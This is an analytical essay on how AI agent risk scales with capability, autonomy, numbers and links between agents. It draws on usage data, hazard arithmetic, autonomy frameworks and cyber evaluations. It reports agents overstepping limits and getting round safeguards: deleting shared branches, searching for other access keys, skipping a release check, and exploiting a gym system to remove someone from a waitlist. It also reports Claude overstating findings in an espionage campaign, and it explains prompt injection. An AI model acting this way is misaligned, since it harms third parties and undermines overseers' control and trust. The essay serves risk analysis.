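# Does risk from AI agents grow with their deployment, and should agents face hard capability limits?

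## What are AI agents, and what does it mean for their risk to grow?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction at each step. For example, an agent with access to a browser and a payment card can buy a train ticket, while a chatbot can answer a question about train times. The idea predates current systems. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes thermostats. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, narrows the definition to software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions within some environment.

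Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that at the start of that year, people outside the software industry began to let OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source program OpenClaw manage their calendars, read and write their files, control their browsers and run scripts. Whether risk grows with this use depends on what "grows" means, and evidence that it grows in one sense may not show that it grows in another.

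### How an agent carries out a task

Suppose a user asks an agent to move her dentist appointment because it clashes with a trip on Thursday. The agent consists mainly of a language model and ordinary software that feeds the model text and acts on its output. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce the text that should come next. The software first puts together the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools (here a calendar and a browser), and the agent's memory, which is any notes kept from earlier sessions, such as a note that this user prefers mornings.

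The model processes all this and produces a short command, rather than an answer, to open the calendar at Thursday. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the result to the text. The model then uses the longer text to produce a second command, which opens the dentist's booking page. The page offers Tuesday at nine and Friday at four. A third command checks the calendar again and shows that Tuesday is free. This loop of observing and acting continues until the model produces a closing message instead of a command.

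Permissions determine which commands the software will run. Here the agent may read freely but needs consent to change a booking, so the loop pauses and shows the user the proposed time. After she approves it, the agent issues two more commands, to submit the dentist's form and correct the calendar. An action chain is the series of steps between one human check and the next, so this task had a chain of three actions before the approval and a chain of two after it. The model only issues commands, and the software carries them out, so a developer can restrain an agent either by training the model not to issue a command or by having the software refuse to run it.

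Each running copy of an agent is an instance, and thousands of instances can share one model. Commercial products mostly add more tools, more memory and longer running times to the same loop. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Dots, the agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026. Each Dot has its own cloud computer with a browser, and plugins connect it to over 4,000 apps. It carries context between ChatGPT and the workplace services Slack and Teams, keeps working after its user leaves, and asks for approval before sensitive actions.

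### Autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent may decide and do without a person's approval. It is easily confused with the agent's skill or with how much its tools let it reach. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised, though it has little power. An agent that must ask before each step has low autonomy, even with dozens of tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses this contrast to argue that autonomy is a design decision, since a developer can run the same model with the same tools at any of five levels. The essay names each level after the role left to the user and illustrates all five with the same request, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

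| Level | User's role | What happens with the research report | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and searches; the agent suggests queries, summarises on request and completes code | Full control of the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan; the user hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis | Can edit the plan and take over any part |
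| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which literature to pursue and whether its references are reliable | Can comment, pause and request changes, but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks its own sources and datasets, and stops only for passwords, access keys or a sign-off on the format | Can approve or refuse at those points |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, changing its plan around obstacles | Can read the log and use an emergency off-switch |

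According to the essay, level 5 can be justified mainly in closed environments, or where a user's intervention demonstrably makes the result worse. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

In practice, the top two levels can differ little. The essay compares an agent that earns money online by itself with one that needs a single approval to do the same, and concludes that the risks are similar if the user simply approves. Users who receive many requests may stop reading them. An agent at level 4 may also fail to recognise which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

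An agent's user may not be human. The essay defines a user as whoever issues the request, so a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent is that agent's user. The specialist could be at level 3, consulting its user throughout, without any person checking anything, and a person's approval is what matters for risk.

The level of autonomy is also hard to measure. The essay proposes running an agent on test tasks without help, then adding help one level at a time until it succeeds, and judging its autonomy by how much help it needed. But a clumsy agent built to run alone would also need a lot of help, so it would appear as restrained as a skilled agent built to ask first, even though only the skilled agent would stop before doing damage.

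### How many agents are there?

Nobody publishes a full count of AI agents in use. The best public figures come from OpenAI, and they count users rather than agents. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put Codex's weekly users at more than 5 million in early June, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers. In July the company announced that Codex and its newer ChatGPT Work had together passed 10 million users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). By mid-October the combined figure was above 40 million, according to *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 of reporting by the American publication Every. That is about one in thirty of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reports across its products in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). These figures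 exclude other developers' agents.

The number of users is a poor measure of agent activity, however. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed OpenAI's usage records up to June 2026. Fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens (the small units of text that a model generates) that individual users got from Codex and ChatGPT combined. Among users in organisations, 17.3% had used Codex, and its share of tokens was 63.3%. More than a tenth of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The distinction between agents and chatbots is also not clear-cut in these data, since 60.3% of Codex turns used an external tool, but so did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns.

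Exposure is the amount of agent activity in which harm could occur, and it can be counted in instances, tasks, actions or hours. If one person starts three agents in an afternoon and gives each of them four tasks of fifty actions each, that makes one user, three instances, twelve tasks and six hundred actions. The right count depends on the harm. Any payment an agent makes can go astray, so that risk depends on the number of payments. Hours are a better measure for hijacking, because an intruder has more chances the longer an agent runs.

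### The arithmetic of hazard

Exposure is the first term of a simple identity:

aggregate hazard = exposure × hazard rate × severity

The hazard rate is the chance of a harmful event per unit of exposure, and severity is the average harm per event. Aggregate hazard is the total expected harm from all agents in use. These quantities fit the usual vocabulary of risk assessment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces each risk from a hazard (a potential source of harm) through an event to its consequence. The hazard rate measures how often a hazard leads to an event, and severity measures how bad the consequence is.

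Suppose an agent that pays bills sends money to the wrong account in one of every 1,000 tasks, losing an average of $500 each time. The expected loss is $500 over 1,000 tasks and $5,000 over 10,000 tasks.

The chance that at least one payment goes wrong is a different quantity. A single task goes right with probability 1 − p. If the tasks are independent, all n of them go right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of one or more failures is

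1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001, the chance of at least one wrong payment is about 10% for 100 tasks, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. It can hardly rise after that, but the expected number of wrong payments keeps growing in proportion to the number of tasks, from 5 in 5,000 to 50 in 50,000. The expected total is the more useful figure for losses that people can absorb many times over, but if they could not recover from a harm, the chance of it happening even once is what matters. The formula also depends heavily on errors being independent, and a fault in a model that many instances share would break that assumption.

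Under this identity, total harm and harm per task can move in opposite directions. If use rises tenfold while the hazard rate falls to a fifth of its earlier level, a developer could truthfully say that each task has become five times safer, and a critic could truthfully say that total harm has doubled. OpenAI's count of weekly agent users roughly quadrupled between July and October 2026, so expected harm per user would have had to fall by about three quarters to keep total harm constant.

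### Four claims about growing risk

The claim that agents are becoming riskier can mean that risk grows with each agent's capability, its autonomy, the number of agents, or the links between agents. Any one of these four claims can be true while the other three are false, but even careful documents conflate them. For example, the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* cites, combined capability and autonomy when it associated "low-level autonomous capabilities" with "significantly higher risk".

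Risk from agents can grow with their capability. A criminal who uses an agent to look for a way into a hospital's computers might fail with a weak model but succeed with a stronger one. Requiring approval for every step wouldn't stop the attack, because the person giving approval wants it to work, and a second copy of the agent would add little once the first had found a way in. Chin treats a model's capability as itself the hazard in cases like this, but stresses that such capabilities are dual-use. The hospital's own staff could use the same skill to find the security hole first.

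Giving an agent more autonomy can raise the risk even if the model stays the same. For example, a family might use an agent to delete duplicates from its only photo archive. A family member who approves each deletion catches the agent's mistakes, but if she turns approval off, the agent will delete photos it should have kept. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes, so in this case risk falls as capability rises. Splitting the folders between two copies of the agent would not raise the risk, because the total number of deletions would stay the same.

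Risk can grow just because more agents are in use. For example, agents might book restaurant tables, each for its own user and with no contact between them. Some restaurants post the wrong opening hours, so some diners arrive to find the restaurant closed. Ten times as many agents making bookings means about ten times as many wasted evenings. A better model would read the same wrong hours, and a user who approves the booking wouldn't know they were wrong. People control this kind of growth as long as they are the ones starting the agents, which is one reason self-replication, in which an agent sets up further working copies of itself, gets separate attention.

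Links between agents can do harm even when there are only two agents. Two shops might each use an agent to price the same product. The first agent charges 5% more than the rival shop because its own shop offers better service, and the second matches its rival's price. Either rule would be harmless against a competitor with a fixed price, but together they raise the price by 5% a round, to more than eleven times its starting level after fifty rounds. A more capable model following the same rule would reach the same price. A clerk who checked each change against the shop's rule would approve every one, and adding a hundred agents in unrelated trades would make no difference. Chin classes a risk as multi-agent when nobody can trace the harm to a single agent. He also draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small faults in complex, tightly coupled systems can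 combine into a catastrophe even when the individual components appear to work as intended.

In the identity, the number of agents affects exposure. Autonomy mainly affects the hazard rate, by removing checks. Capability affects both the hazard rate and the severity, and not always in the same direction, since an agent that seldom errs may be given access to larger accounts for that reason. Links between agents are harder to place because they make the hazard rate depend on how many other agents are active, so doubling the number of agents need not simply double the harm. Remedies also act on different factors. An approval rule would save the photographs but would not help the hospital. A cap on the number of agents would mean fewer diners wasted an evening, but the two shops' prices would keep rising.

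## Why do tools and long chains of actions create paths to harm that nobody planned?

A chatbot's mistake does further harm only if a person acts on it. An agent's commands take effect directly, so an agent that misreads something can delete a file or send a payment by mistake, and in a long chain it may take many more steps before anyone checks its work.

### Tools that act

Many developers publish the tools they write for agents, so researchers can partly measure how many can change anything. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, sorted 177,436 of these tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, as a search engine does, and reasoning tools analyse it. Action tools change something outside the agent, by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. An agent without action tools can still mislead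 its user, but it can't act on its own error. Stein mentions agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, which they could do only because they had tools for it.

Developers bundle such tools into small programs called servers, which follow the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Stein collected 73,338 possible servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and the tool registry Smithery, then used a language model to discard documentation and unrelated code, which left 19,388. The same model labelled the tools. To check the labels, fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

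Action tools made up 36% of the published tools. Their share of downloads, a closer measure of use, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools, which operate a browser or a whole computer instead of a single service. These are hard to assess in advance, since the same mouse click can open a timetable or submit a tax return. Monthly downloads of all servers also rose from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026, so downloads of action tools grew far more than their share did.

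However, a download records only an installation, and Stein could not observe whether an agent then called the tool. Only 3,854 of the servers had download figures, and Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. The sample excludes companies' private tools and leans towards programmers, with 90% of server downloads going to software and IT. The 65% is therefore much weaker evidence of what agents do than of what developers equip them to do.

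Records of actual tool calls look less alarming. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude rated 998,481 calls from customers' software, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The two figures are compatible because much of agents' work is editing files, and an edited file usually has an earlier version to restore. But 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 calls, and the sample over-represents long programming jobs with many small edits. Tools for actions that are harder to undo are also spreading. Stein counted 47 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

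### How a single agent goes wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several entries from the company's internal log of misbehaviour by its own agents. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to a colleague.

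Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve, from honest mistakes about what an action will affect. The distinction matters for prevention because a stricter rule about permission can stop an overeager agent, but an agent that mistakes a shared database for a test copy may follow the rule and still cause damage.

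Agents often become overeager when they meet an obstacle. One agent in the log got an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access keys. Another tried to release some software, failed an automatic check, and tried again with the option that skips the check. In both cases the obstacle was a safeguard, but nothing in the task distinguished it from other technical problems. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test went much further in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

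The same pattern appeared in an ordinary errand in Australia. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, running on Claude, to book him into a popular morning class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's software and used it to reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waiting list, which Andrew had not asked for. *Avustralya'da yapay zeka, kullanıcısını spor dersine kaydetmek için başka birini listeden sildi* (Demir, 2026) adds that this person was ahead of Andrew in the queue for an earlier class, and that the agent said it had acted to test its capabilities and could not restore the entry. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, and both articles rely on one report by the Australian broadcaster ABC. Still, the booking system accepted the removal at once, so nobody could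 object until the place was gone.

Hostile text can redirect an agent even when its user and developer have done nothing wrong. This attack, known as prompt injection, is possible because whatever a tool returns joins the text that the model processes. An instruction hidden in a web page therefore reaches the model through the same channel as the user's request. Stein points out that the attack works only if the agent comes across the text, which is more likely on the open web, and has a tool that can carry out the instruction.

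Those two requirements explain why permissions can be dangerous in combination. Suppose an agent can read its user's email, open web pages and send messages. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but together they let an attacker use a web page to instruct the agent to find a password-reset email and forward it to a stranger. Three different companies may have written the tools, and the user may have switched them on months apart, so nobody has reviewed the combination. Checking combinations is also a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 40 tools form 780.

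Permissions can also stay in place after they stop making sense. Anthropic found that many users who approve commands by hand also set blanket rules allowing any command of a certain type, to save clicking. If such a rule stayed in force after the user switched to a mode with an automated check, the most dangerous commands would skip the check, so the company's software drops the rule when the user switches.

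### The arithmetic of long chains

The formula for the chance of at least one failure applies to the steps of a chain as well as to separate tasks. If each step has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000, the same as for the bill-paying agent's errors. To keep the risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, the chance of harm per step would have to be about one in 100,000.

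Chains are also getting longer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default. If that means nine times as many steps, a chain of 100 steps becomes one of 900, and the chance of harm rises from 10% to 59% at the same hazard per step.

This arithmetic assumes that every step is equally likely to cause harm and that steps fail independently. Nobody has measured harm per step well enough to test either assumption directly. The closest evidence is how often agents fail to complete tasks of different lengths.

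### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The research organisation METR gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and timed how long people needed for each. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model fits these data about as well as METR's own curve. In this model an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time, so its success rate decays like a radioactive isotope:

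chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, and METR measured 15.

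Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, where failing any one fails the task, and that agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put them at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%. People may be better at repairing their errors, though Ord noted that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

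In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

chance of success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

In the Weibull curve, λ sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes. A k of 1 gives a constant hazard, and a lower k gives one that falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, where a constant hazard predicts 25%, but on short tasks it does worse than a constant hazard predicts. For an agent with a 59-minute horizon, the length at which it succeeds 99% of the time drops from 51 seconds to about 3. Ord warned that another curve, which fits slightly better, puts this 99% horizon twenty times higher than the Weibull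 does, and that one cannot tell from the data which is right. This uncertainty matters for harm because a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm per step falls in the high-reliability range where the curves disagree.

The decline in hazard may also be an illusion. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour of work, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. One-hour tasks then succeed 60% of the time and two-hour tasks 45%. If every task had the same constant hazard, the 60% figure would imply only 36% for two-hour tasks. The hazard therefore seems to fall, even though it is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved more generally that success curves of the kind METR fits cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

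Zhao then tested whether the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, an assumption needed to estimate a hazard from such curves. Two openly published models worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. In the first experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 573 of 800 did when the task continued to step 48. The second model showed a larger gap. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. When Zhao set the second half as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate value, errors fell back to the level of the short task. These models only did arithmetic and used no tools, but if the same holds for agents with tools, a check that confirms an intermediate result and restarts the work would make each later step safer as well as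 shortening the chain.

Even a settled curve for task failure would be a poor guide to harm. Most failures on a benchmark hurt nobody, since the agent gives up or hands in work that fails a test. An agent can also succeed and do harm, as the one that booked Andrew's class did. Error correction widens the gap between failure and harm. If an agent notices and corrects nine errors in ten before they matter, a hazard of 0.1% per step becomes 0.01%, and the chance of harm over 1,000 steps falls from 63% to about 10%. However, correction can't restore a deleted waiting-list place. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy early on will also probably act on that belief at every later step, so harmful steps will come in clusters. For the same average hazard, more chains will then finish without harm, but the bad ones will be worse. The 63% and 10% figures therefore show how small risks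 accumulate, but should not be taken as forecasts.

### Does risk rise as people cede control?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that more risks arise as users cede more control to an agent. Its scale ranks systems by how much of the program's operation the model determines, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses five user roles.

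| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only the text that the program displays | The whole operation of the program |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What the tools do |
| Multi-step agent | Which tools to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which tools exist |
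| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing, unless someone adds a constraint |

Mitchell and colleagues gathered statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and identified fourteen values that agents might serve or harm. They found that raising an agent's level of autonomy both helps and harms five of these values, including efficiency and assistiveness, and puts the other nine, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security, increasingly at risk. For example, an inaccurate agent at the tool-call level chooses the wrong tool, a multi-step agent compounds its errors, and a fully autonomous agent may produce results unrelated to what anyone wanted. At the first four levels, developers can block the agent's contact with outsiders because they control the code it can reach, but an agent that writes its own code may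 open a security breach they did not foresee.

Mitchell and colleagues are right to stress that when an agent has several permissions, operations that seem safe one at a time can cause harm together. But their argument is conceptual, and they did not run one model at two levels of autonomy on the same tasks and count the accidents. The evidence they close with is an analogy to a false alarm in 1980, when a computer warned of more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people cross-checked the warning. Their top level of autonomy is also ambiguous. They define full autonomy as writing and running code beyond predefined constraints, but their scale mentions only writing and running new code, which coding agents do routinely, often while asking permission for each command.

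The claim also depends on people using the control they keep, and they often don't. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission requests. A high rate could mean that most requests were fine, so the company ran an experiment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes how it replaced one request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 to 943.

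Suppose 0.1% of an agent's steps are dangerous commands. If a person catches 13.6% of them, the chance that at least one gets through in 100 steps is 8%. If a check catches 89%, the chance is 9% over 900 steps, so the agent can take nine times as many steps for about the same risk. Anthropic sells the product and had a reason to welcome this result, and in an earlier test the check did somewhat worse, missing 17% of 52 real overeager actions. At that rate, the chance over 900 steps would be 14%. Each step would still be much safer than under human approval, although the user would have ceded more control.

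The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that control has several parts, and giving up a weak one can make room for a stronger one. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concluded that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. Someone who watches a few important actions, with an automated check on the rest, may prevent more harm than someone who clicks through hundreds of approval requests.

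However, more frequent interruption may not mean that people catch more harmful actions. When Anthropic sorted the reasons people interrupted Claude, the most common were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and to stop Claude when it was slow or excessive (17%). Danger was not among the common reasons. Interrupting also comes too late when an action is instant and irreversible.

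Mitchell and colleagues can defend their main conclusion without their general rule that every transfer of control adds risk. They accept semi-autonomous systems, and an automated check that the agent cannot alter is the kind of human-set constraint they want to keep. The evidence from approvals counts against the general rule, but not against the narrower worry about an agent that can rewrite or evade whatever would stop it.

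### The case for AI that does not act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, go further and question whether advanced AI needs to be an agent at all. They are mainly concerned with future agents more capable than people. They argue that nobody knows how to specify a goal without loopholes, much as nobody can write a law without them, and that a more capable agent will find more of the loopholes. An agent may also learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it later. An agent with almost any goal has reasons to keep itself running and to gain resources, since both help it reach that goal. Because the harm could be extreme and its likelihood is unknown, they invoke the precautionary principle, as others have for geoengineering.

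They propose a system called Scientist AI, with one component that generates theories to explain data and another that uses the theories to answer questions. Both attach probabilities to their output. The system has no goal to pursue in the world, so an error leads to a bad estimate, which a person can still question before acting. To keep it from becoming an agent, they would train it on an objective that does not depend on its effects on the world. They could also have it make predictions for an imagined world in which it does not exist, so that it could not, for example, sway an election by forecasting the winner.

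Bengio and colleagues think such a system could help human scientists, help build more capable AI safely, and guard agents. As a guard, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high. They also list less drastic measures, such as narrowing an agent's knowledge, limiting the scope of its actions and limiting how far ahead it can plan. Booth (2025), in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, reported that Bengio was launching a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the system.

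Critics doubt both the design and its timing. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the method would fall short in theory and in practice, and that a successful version would run into the same alignment failures as agents. One weak point is that the method makes forecasts for an imagined world in which nobody reads them. A forecast that a shop will not run out of flour may be wrong once customers read it and change their plans. Podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio recorded in April 2026, reports a more practical objection, that leading models advance so fast and cost so much to match that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

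People use agents to do things such as move an appointment, which a system that only estimates probabilities cannot do. Bengio has since extended the design, and according to Wiblin he now believes that the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Such an agent would again need tools and run long chains of actions. If the predictor let through one harmful action in every 10,000 steps, a 1,000-step task would still carry about a 10% chance of harm.

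## How do agents change what a malicious user can do?

An attacker can use their own agent to carry out an attack or take over an agent the victim deployed for ordinary work. Most of the public evidence on both comes from computer intrusion, where testers can count how often an attack succeeds. The danger from attackers' own agents depends mainly on how capable those agents are and who can get them. But each agent a company deploys is another possible target for takeover, even if attackers run no agents themselves.

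### Skill, cost and parallel attempts

A chatbot can explain an attack, but its user still has to carry out each step and work out why something failed. An agent takes the steps itself, reads the error messages and tries again. Its user mainly needs to choose a target and recognise a useful result, which takes much less training. Many people with a motive to break into a company's network lack the skill, so agents can enlarge the group of possible attackers.

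Agents also lower the cost of each attempt. A criminal who only wants money will try an attack when

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

Some small firms have been safe partly because they were not worth an expert's time to attack, and cheap attempts by agents remove that protection. Suppose that breaking into a small firm would earn a criminal $5,000 and that one attempt in ten succeeds, so an attempt is worth $500 on average. An expert who needs 20 hours at $100 an hour would cost $2,000, so the criminal leaves the firm alone. If an agent can make the same attempt with $85 of computation, the criminal gains $415 on average. The 20 hours and the $85 are real figures from tests on simulated company networks by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one of these networks would take an expert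 20 hours, and that a long run by the model Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85.

An attacker can also run many instances of an agent at once. If each attempt on a network has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, since copies of one model may get stuck at the same obstacle and a failed attempt can alert the victim. An attacker who spreads the instances over different victims largely avoids both problems, and the number of break-ins then grows roughly in proportion to the attempts.

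### An espionage campaign run largely by agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, peaking at several operations per second, and tracked each target separately. People chose the targets and decided at a few points whether to continue, for example before Claude used stolen passwords or took data out.

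In one stage of the work, Claude ran for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. With four-hour runs and ten-minute reviews, one person could keep up with 24 agents. In practice, reviewing was harder than this suggests, because Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check everything. This unreliability, which also troubles ordinary users, limited how far the attackers could expand.

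Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups may now be able to mount attacks on this scale. The campaign is only indirect evidence for that, since the group was professional and well funded and had built its own system to coordinate the agents. The campaign is clearer evidence that skilled attackers can do much more work with the same number of people. However, the group relied overwhelmingly on free, widely available security tools, so a less skilled imitator would not have to build many of their own. Anthropic could see only the use of its own models.

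### How fast is attack capability growing?

AISI measures the pace with a time horizon like METR's, but for cybersecurity tasks and at 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold per year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth per year. Two models released after the February estimate, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, which used a 50% success rate and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

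The most recent part of the curve is the least certain. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and experts estimated the duration of most tasks instead of timing them. On the other hand, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep old and new models comparable. Without this limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon for them.

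Longer tests on simulated networks are closer to a real intrusion because the agent has to plan and carry out a sequence of steps. The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take an expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

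| Simulated network | Defences | Runs in which the model completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak, with planted flaws | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10; a later version of Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak, with planted flaws | The same version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger, with no planted flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra: all 11 that finished; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

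An attacker can also make up for some missing skill by paying for more computation. AISI gave each run on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, and models got further along the 32 steps as they used more. AISI expects further improvement with a higher token limit, and it found that recent models benefit most from extra tokens. The amounts of money are small. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run on Zero Energy took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168.

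These results do not measure success against real companies. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team may matter a great deal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that average success in simulated network attacks rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, but success at evading detection hardly changed, rising from 51% to 52%.

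Testers also differ on how well these models do against strong defences. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of cyber capability partly as the ability to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI believes both Astra models reach this level, and AISI considers that its own results support this view. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Most organisations are not fully hardened, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into a real company, Hugging Face, in July.

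### The victim's own agent as a way in

An attacker who takes over someone else's agent doesn't need their own agent or computing budget. The agent already has its owner's permissions, and its actions can look like ordinary work. If a company runs 50 agents, and attackers have an independent 1% chance of taking over each one in a year, they have about a 40% chance of taking over at least one. If the agents share a model or a tool, a single flaw might let attackers take over all of them.

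The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is the largest known case in which attackers used a victim's own AI. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) reports that the exchange lost $6.34 billion and has since replenished 98% of the affected assets. The FBI blamed North Korea. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* outlines the attack, which began in June. The attackers compromised two engineers' computers using a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement. On 20 October, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers.

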